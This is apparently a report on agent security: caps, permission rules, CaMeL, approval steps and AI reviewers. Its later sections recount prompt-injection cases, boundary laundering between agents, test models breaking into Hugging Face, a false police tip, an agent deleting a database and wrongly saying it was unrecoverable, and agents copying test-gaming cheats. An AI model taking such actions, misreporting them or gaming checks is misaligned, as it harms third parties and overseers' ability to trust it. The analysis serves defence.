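Spending caps are the easiest limit to put a number on. The invoice agent's guardrail misses an average of 0.85 harmful actions a day, which cost the company $1,700. Assume that these are all payments, and that the company now requires a person's approval for any payment above $500. If the approvers catch every harmful payment above the cap, each of the remaining ones can cost at most $500, so the average daily loss is at most

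0.85 × $500 = $425.

The loss falls by at least three quarters, even though the guardrail is no better and nobody has had to predict what form the next fraud will take.

The assumption about the approvers is generous, and the 0.85 depends on how many harmful bills arrive. A fraudster who learns about the cap could send a hundred bills for $500 in a day. If 17% got through, the company would lose about $8,500. The agent could also get a fraudulent $12,000 bill past the cap by splitting it into 24 payments of $500, just as it split one to avoid needing a manager's signature.

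The company therefore needs to cap totals as well as single payments. A cap on everything the agent pays in a day would do little against fraud, because it must be higher than the honest bills, which might come to $200,000. A better cap would limit total unsupervised payments to accounts the company first paid within the past month to $1,000 a day. This would delay few honest suppliers, and would hold losses through new accounts to that amount even if the guardrail failed completely. But the payment system has to decide which accounts are new, using records the agent can't edit.

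### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Caps work less well for information, because a single email can contain a company's most valuable secret. Security researchers therefore look at which abilities, in combination, let an outsider use an agent to steal data. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email assistant has all three. A spam message can contain instructions to forward the contents of the inbox to the attacker.

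Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate externally.

Property C is wider than Willison's because it includes changing things, so the rule covers fraudulent payments as well as leaks. An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't run without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The invoice agent has all three, since it reads strangers' bills, uses the company's bank account and sends money. The table shows how removing any one property would change Meta's email assistant and the invoice agent.

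| Property removed | Email assistant | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Reads only bills that staff have already checked |
| B: sensitive systems and private data | Works in a test environment without the real inbox | Sorts bills and asks suppliers for missing details, without access to bank accounts or company records |
| C: changes and external communication | Drafts messages for the user to approve, or writes only to trusted recipients | Prepares payments for a person to release |

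All three versions of the invoice agent are safer, but none does the whole job alone. Meta concedes that some uses people want won't easily fit the rule, such as background work where stopping to ask a person is disruptive. The rule supports the claim that permissions can make agents safer, but counts against the claim that they can do so without slowing anything down.

An agent can sometimes get around this by changing which properties it has partway through a task. It could search the web with no private data available, then permanently give up external communication before opening the company's files. Any instructions it picked up on the web would still be in its context, but it would have no way to send the files out.

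Meta says the rule addresses only the worst consequences of prompt injection. It doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user clicks through a warning without reading it.

### CaMeL, or planning before reading

The invoice agent could keep all three properties more safely if strangers' text could not influence which actions it takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposed a system called CaMeL that aims for this, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how it works. The following example applies CaMeL to a request to pay a particular supplier's bill.

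1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the bill, and writes a short program. The program finds the bill, extracts the amount and order number, looks up the supplier's account and makes the payment.
2. A second model, the quarantined reader, reads the bill and returns the amount and order number. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answers.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
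4. Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

The planning model never reads the white text's instruction to update the supplier's bank details, and its program has no step for editing records, so the instruction has no effect. The white text might still cause the reading model to return $9,000 for a $4,000 bill. The label shows that the amount came from a stranger's document, so a rule could block the payment unless the amount matches the company's own purchase order. CaMeL blocks this second attack only if somebody has written that rule.

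CaMeL tracks where an email's contents came from, so it can allow one email and refuse another. A sandbox can't make that distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, planted instructions can still get an agent to send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated jobs such as banking and office work, with attacks planted in what the agent reads. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also stopped nearly all the attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). One likely reason for the lower completion rate is that some jobs are hard to plan before reading anything. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the latest email from a client requires, the planning model can't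 know the steps. Michael and Roesner also identify lack of flexibility as the weak point of designs that separate planning from reading.

These are results from 2025, and researchers have since extended the design. CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to take it, so a long job can fail at its last step after hours of wasted work. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of the possible sequences of steps, then tests them against rules such as

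AG(send money ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted)).

AG means that the rule must hold at every point on every path, so the agent must never send money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. When a plan breaks a rule, the software finds a sequence of steps that breaks it and prompts the planning model for a new plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. The payment rule would also stop the invoice agent from paying any amount read from a bill, so the plan would have to take the amount from the purchase order.

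A more serious gap appears when agents give work to other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which a coordinator could call on one agent to search a database and another to send messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the instruction as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

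The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. They argue that, under a mild assumption, any system in which agents call other agents this way has the same weakness if one of them reads untrusted data, even when each agent is secure on its own. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% average may understate the risk, because an attacker who knows the design can choose the route that works.

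Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest of the five tested. This is encouraging for the calibration argument because it suggests that better models could reduce the number of tasks lost to this kind of protection. An AI guardrail, by contrast, also has to withstand attackers who use the better models.

### Harm that the permissions allow

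Permissions control what an agent can do, but the same action can be right in one situation and wrong in another. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it to keep processing bills. The supplier is approved and the price is within the spending limit, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. To prevent this, the company would need a separate rule that new commitments require approval, and the payment system would need some way to recognise them.

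The problem is worse for agents with broad tasks and internet access. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade one of its maintainers to approve it. The agents didn't have to escape from their sandbox, because it allowed the connections they used. Bhushan attributes this to the agents being able to do more than anyone meant to authorise. A stricter allowlist would have blocked these actions, but it would also prevent an agent from doing legitimate work on public software.

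Permissions that seem safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records, and one with a command line and unrestricted internet access can bypass controls on its other tools. OpenAI therefore recommends testing tools in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and longer chains add many more combinations.

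Attackers can also exploit an agent's access through other software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took these actions. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its access on behalf of someone who has less.

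In the same example, the company checked the agent's permissions only at installation. Access often grows this way. Someone adds a permission for a one-off job and forgets to remove it, or a supplier updates a read-only connection so that it can also make changes. Some systems check permission only at startup and keep relying on the result after it should have expired. OpenAI recommends time-limited access and a review before an agent can use any capability added by an update.

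Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Twelve of the 21 permission systems Michael and Roesner reviewed tried to reduce this work for users, for example by letting them write rules in plain language or by having AI predict what they would want. The researchers also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most either asked the user for frequent decisions or left those decisions to an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control. The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

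This is less of a problem for the invoice agent, which does the same job every day. A security team could probably cover most of its work with a few dozen rules. A general office assistant might book travel in the morning and edit contracts in the afternoon, so the access it needs changes with each request. OpenAI warns that if the company makes its rules too strict, staff may switch to unsupervised tools.

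### Government advice on access and identity

Six agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), back the Australian guidance, published on 1 May 2026. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies value least privilege, but they don't treat it as sufficient reason to let agents do sensitive work. Taken literally, their advice would rule out the invoice agent, which handles bank details and money. Yet they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

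The US government published more technical advice in October, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) from NIST (the US standards institute), NSA and CISA. The advice is voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The three agencies recommend giving agents only the access their tasks require, discarding each computing environment after one use, and sending any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway. They also tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A company that follows this advice has to test each permission by trying to get around it, preferably before an agent does, because a limit that appears in the settings may not work.

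Guidance on identity is less advanced. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a possible NIST project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The standards under consideration include OAuth, which already lets people give one app limited access to their account on another, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses.

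The government has the same problem with its own agents. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system for identifying agents across agencies, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In September, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in October it published design principles for agent identity.

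In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked the most important areas for improving AI security. Permission frameworks for agents came third, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems and better sharing of information about incidents. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, including one that sells tools for monitoring agents.

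## Asking a person before the agent acts

The calculation for the $500 cap assumed that approvers refuse every harmful payment they see. In practice, they approve many of them, and the best test so far suggests they get worse at catching harmful actions as approval requests become more frequent.

### How an approval request works

An approval step makes the agent wait for a person's answer before it takes any type of action that requires consent.

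Products differ in which actions need a person's approval. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Permission modes*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works freely inside a sandbox and asks only when it needs to go outside it. For office agents, Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes a separate approval switch for each tool, so an agent could look up a bill freely but would have to ask before paying it.

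The person usually sees very little when asked to approve an action. An example Claude Code request in Anthropic's documentation shows a one-line description ("Run the test suite"), the command and four options. Two of the options are a plain yes and a no. The other two approve the command and also reduce future requests, either by stopping Claude Code from asking about that kind of command or by switching to automatic approval.

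When a person refuses an action, the program normally passes the refusal to the model, which then tries something else. This is useful if the new attempt is safer, but the new attempt could also be a way around the refusal, as with the split $12,000 bill.

An agent also needs a rule for when nobody answers its request for approval, and *What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) points out that demonstrations tend to skip this case. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* gives sample code for an expense claim that waits up to seven days for an answer. Claude Code has a mode that refuses any action needing approval instead of asking. Agents should also refuse a payment if nobody answers in time. Otherwise a fraudster could send a bill on Friday evening and wait for the time limit to pass. This rule makes honest suppliers wait whenever the approver is on holiday.

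### What users see and what the software enforces

Requiring approval protects users only if the agent waits for it. In Michael and Roesner's trials of commercial agents, the Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In one case it created an email draft after the software had marked the request as not requiring approval, according to the browser's log. Users could prevent this only by cutting off the tool entirely. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who trusted the label would have wrongly believed that Claude needed approval to create it.

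Michael and Roesner found other mismatches. Users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, could not revoke its access to a folder after granting it, and old sessions kept that access when reopened. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail through its remote browser, although the ordinary chat needed permission to open Gmail. Codex's use of an AI reviewer was more transparent, because the reviewer had a visible setting and was off by default. Only six of the 21 academic designs clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The researchers could only observe the commercial products from outside, and the companies update them often.

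The action can also change after the person approves it. If the invoice agent can edit the account number between approval and payment, the money can go to an account the reviewer never approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying each approval to the exact details the reviewer saw and checking again if any of them change.

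### How carefully people look

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic gives no sample size for either figure. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer of the invoice agent's 10,000 daily actions would approve 99.95% of them.

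In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files may refuse more often. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because they were the same throughout a session. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval.

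People outside the software industry did better in a shorter test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. They took 142 seconds in total, or about eight per action.

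A second group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When unrequested actions came up for approval, they approved two thirds of them, and the group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions overall. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. Still, most participants seem to have used the rules to put off decisions, and then approved actions readily when asked.

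Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The data covers all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The increase may overstate how much individuals change, since people who trust the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

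Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This approach makes sense for a half-hour coding job whose changes a programmer can reverse. It would offer little protection with the invoice agent, because a payment takes one request and the money may be gone before anyone can interrupt.

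*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do to the files. Some cases involved both.

### The invoice agent's approval queue

If a person spends 20 seconds on each of the invoice agent's actions, a day's work takes

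10,000 × 20 seconds = 200,000 seconds ≈ 56 hours.

That is seven people working eight-hour days and doing nothing else. If the guardrail runs first and a person reviews only the roughly 44 actions it stops, at two minutes each, the total is

44 × 2 minutes = 88 minutes,

or about an hour and a half. The reviewer spends six times as long on each decision and still finishes before lunch.

This arrangement also lets the reviewer override the guardrail. The guardrail stops an average of 4.15 harmful actions a day, but each of them goes through if the reviewer approves it. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and found that how often reviewers approve harmful actions depends partly on what they see.

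One of their scenarios resembles the invoice agent's case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals, but planted text leads it to copy the raw invoice data into the attachment. The request to send the file looks normal, with an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. Across all scenarios, volunteers who saw a conventional request approved 55% of the harmful actions. The figure was 24% among volunteers who saw the user's original instruction, the relevant history and a statement of what the action would do.

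The table applies these approval rates, and the rate from Anthropic's test, to the harmful actions that the invoice agent's guardrail stops.

| Share of stopped harmful actions the reviewer approves | Harmful actions carried out per day | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (perfect reviewer) | 0.85 | $1,700 |
| 24% (Hossain and colleagues, statement of consequences) | 1.85 | $3,700 |
| 55% (Hossain and colleagues, conventional request) | 3.13 | $6,300 |
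| 86.4% (Anthropic's testers) | 4.44 | $8,900 |

An accounts clerk who knows the suppliers may be a much better reviewer than a volunteer or a paid tester. But if the reviewer were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the guardrail would prevent only about $1,000 of the original $10,000 loss.

Volunteers took longer to decide when the request gave them better information. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional request, 33 with the statement of consequences and 39 with a complete log of events in time order. The log contained the same facts as the statement, and volunteers who used it approved 32.5% of harmful actions. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence added only a small benefit, which could be due to chance.

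### Replacing the approver with another model

Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved routine approvals from people to AI. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside its project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's requests but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. This makes the classifier less likely to approve an action because of the agent's arguments or instructions planted in a document.

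The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of dangerous actions. These are the rates assumed earlier for the invoice agent's guardrail. The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

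In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. An accounts manager who tells an invoice agent to clear the backlog, for example, probably doesn't mean it should pay the disputed bills.

When the classifier blocks an action, the model receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program hands control back to a person, or shuts down if nobody is there.

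Newer results vary widely with the test. In the study with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) reports an 81% miss rate on requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. In that test, more than a third of the actions that changed anything were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. Of the actions it did check, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

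Another weakness is that a command's text may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files, which deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another. In the paper's tests, harm still occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. Both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models, so this tests Anthropic's design more than its product. The paper's own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows an AI approver what changed. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks. This approach works for files, but not for actions such as a real bank transfer, which a company can't try out and then undo.

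OpenAI's AI reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions by the company's own agents. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so only three reached a person. In this example, the sandbox spared people far more interruptions than the reviewer did. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

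In Anthropic's comparison with human testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only six that it allowed. Adding those people as a second check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

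### Which decisions to leave to people

A common proposal for reducing approval fatigue is to ask people only about actions that are rare, consequential and easy to understand. Some evidence supports this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they show that people engage when they understand the choice. Filtering also makes each request more worth reading, since about one in 11 of the invoice agent's stopped actions is harmful.

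The objection is that a reviewer who seldom refuses anything stops checking requests, even if there are few of them. Hossain and colleagues expect this habit to be the main danger when harmful requests are rare. Their experiment couldn't test it, because half of its requests were harmful. Better safeguards could make the problem worse. If tighter permissions removed nine tenths of the harmful actions before they reached the guardrail, only about one in 100 of its alarms would be real, and the reviewer would have even less reason to pay attention.

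On balance, the evidence supports asking people for approval less often, and not relying on that approval as the last defence against a loss the company can't absorb. If software can establish that an action breaks a rule, it should block the action without asking anyone. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions automatically, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. They suggest leaving cases to people when the monitor lacks the evidence to decide.

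For the invoice agent, one such case is a supplier's change of bank details. The system could require the approver to phone the supplier, using a number from the company's own records, before it accepts the new account. The call takes minutes, and the approver can't complete this check by clicking "yes" out of habit. The company could also add a few simulated fraudulent bills to the queue each month and count how many the approver refuses. If the approver catches only half, the company should set its spending caps assuming that half of the real fraudulent bills get through too.

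## How safeguards fail together in real incidents

A company that doubts its guardrail can add a second check to catch what the first one misses, but this helps less if the two tend to fail at the same time. In the most serious incidents of 2026, several safeguards failed together, partly because testers had switched some of them off.

### Two checks with a common weakness

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a second guardrail, which also misses 17% of harmful actions. A harmful payment now goes through only if both checks miss it. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is

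0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 2.9%.

Harmful actions that get through fall from 0.85 to 0.14 a day, and the average daily loss falls from $1,700 to about $290.

But two checks are rarely independent. Let *p* be each check's miss rate, and let β be the share of its misses that come from a cause the two checks have in common. The common cause makes both checks miss at once, with probability β*p*. Each check also misses for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)*p*, and both do so by coincidence with probability ((1 − β)*p*)². The combined miss rate is therefore about

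β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

If half of each check's misses have a common cause, the chance that both miss a harmful action is 0.085 + 0.085² ≈ 9.2%. The invoice agent then carries out 0.46 harmful actions a day, more than three times as many as simple multiplication gives. The table shows the results for other values of β and the effect of adding a third check with the same weakness.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Miss rate with two checks | Average daily loss with two checks | Miss rate with three checks |
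|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | $290 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | $400 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.2% | $920 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 17% | $1,700 | 17% |

When β is 0.5, the third check hardly helps, and adding more checks of the same kind can't bring the miss rate below 8.5%. The company would do better to spend the money on a different kind of check, such as the phone call to the supplier.

One likely common cause is the underlying model. Two AI checks built on the same model may be vulnerable to the same planted text, and in Gray Swan's 2025 competition, attacks that succeeded against one model often worked on others from the same developer. Credentials are another likely cause. If the invoice agent obtains an administrator's login, it may be able to raise its own spending cap and edit the log that would have recorded the change.

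A single setting that turns off several checks is worse than the formula implies, because the miss rate is then 100% instead of 17%. Suppose the two guardrails are otherwise independent, but somebody turns both off one day in 50. The average daily loss rises from $290 to about $480, and the expected loss on a day when both are off is the full $10,000.

The same cases can be hard for two checks that share no components. When Anthropic compared human testers with its automatic classifier, the testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but 15% of those it caught. A buyer can't learn about this overlap from two vendors' separate miss rates, and has to run both checks on the same test cases and count how often both miss.

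### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of their hacking ability. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes which safeguards were running at the time.

The sandbox was on, and OpenAI had tested it, but it had flaws nobody knew about. The protections OpenAI gives its customers' agents, including safety classifiers and the AI reviewer for risky actions, were off. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left them off deliberately to measure the most the models could do. Monitors that read the models' reasoning covered most of the staff's coding agents and many training runs, but not these tests. Ordinary network security monitoring was on and raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in.

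Turning off the classifiers made sense for the test, because a model's hacking ability can't be measured if it refuses to hack. That doesn't explain the missing monitors, since a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm should have little effect on a test score. OpenAI now requires such a monitor whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools.

The missing safeguards might have made a large difference. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculates that its reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This second figure deserves some caution because it describes the monitoring OpenAI had by late August, after weeks of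 studying the incident.

It also assumes that someone would have acted on the alert. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response remained unaware of the messages |
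| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal service | The security team opened an incident and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems | It stopped the intruder and disclosed the incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the break-in | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
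| 19–20 July | An alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI started stopping the tests and found that its own models were responsible |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, which was running the agents. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sign at OpenAI and the investigation that explained it. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. Axios reports that they had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Whether or not the agents used those credentials, this is a real example of a common cause, because one intrusion gave access to the system meant to detect intrusions.

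OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity that triggered a most-severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under a rule like that, the person on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. The rule will be hard to keep if most alarms are false, as they are for the invoice agent.

### Anthropic's test incidents and the false police tip

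Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces them to much the same circumstances. One outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

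The misconfiguration probably weakened another safeguard, the model's training. Training a model not to attack real companies offers less protection if its instructions describe every target as fictional.

Detection was slow. According to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the three organisations involved in the cases Anthropic disclosed in July had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a fourth case from January, which came to light in August while Anthropic was assembling records for an outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

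Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check the company has since added for such tests. If a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, also ran with lowered guardrails, according to Liu and Gold's CNN report, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*. So OpenAI, Anthropic and a government institute all had incidents while deliberately running models with weaker protection than customers get.

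The incidents Anthropic reported in October were milder and didn't all come from hacking tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms, running commands on a server and reaching restricted data on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and attributes most of the cases to persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

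On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website while assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Any checks Anthropic had in place did not stop the submission. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after it was sent.

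The false tip required no special ability. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and filling in a form is one of the simplest things a web agent does. A developer that applies its strictest controls only to its most capable models could easily miss a case like this.

### A deleted database

The best-known case of a coding agent deleting live data happened a year earlier, in July 2025. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the app's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin noticed the loss himself and described it publicly.

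The safeguard that failed was only an instruction, which nothing outside the model enforced, and the agent's login worked on live data as well as test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and the backup worked. Backups depend little on the model or its instructions, so they are a valuable second safeguard, provided that the owner doesn't rely on the agent to say whether they work.

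### Failures that spread between agents

The invoice example has so far assumed a single agent. A company might instead have one agent read the bills, another match them to orders and several more schedule payments, all using a shared log. If one agent gets a $12,000 bill past the approval limit by splitting it into smaller payments, the others can see in the log that this worked.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of copying in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass the faulty test.

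Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even with nothing in the record to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

Catching a cheat does not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code was still there for other agents to read. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. These results suggest that a company should keep blocked attempts out of any log its other agents can read.

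Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six others, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share to 12%. In small teams, a second warning removed nearly all the cheating, but 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

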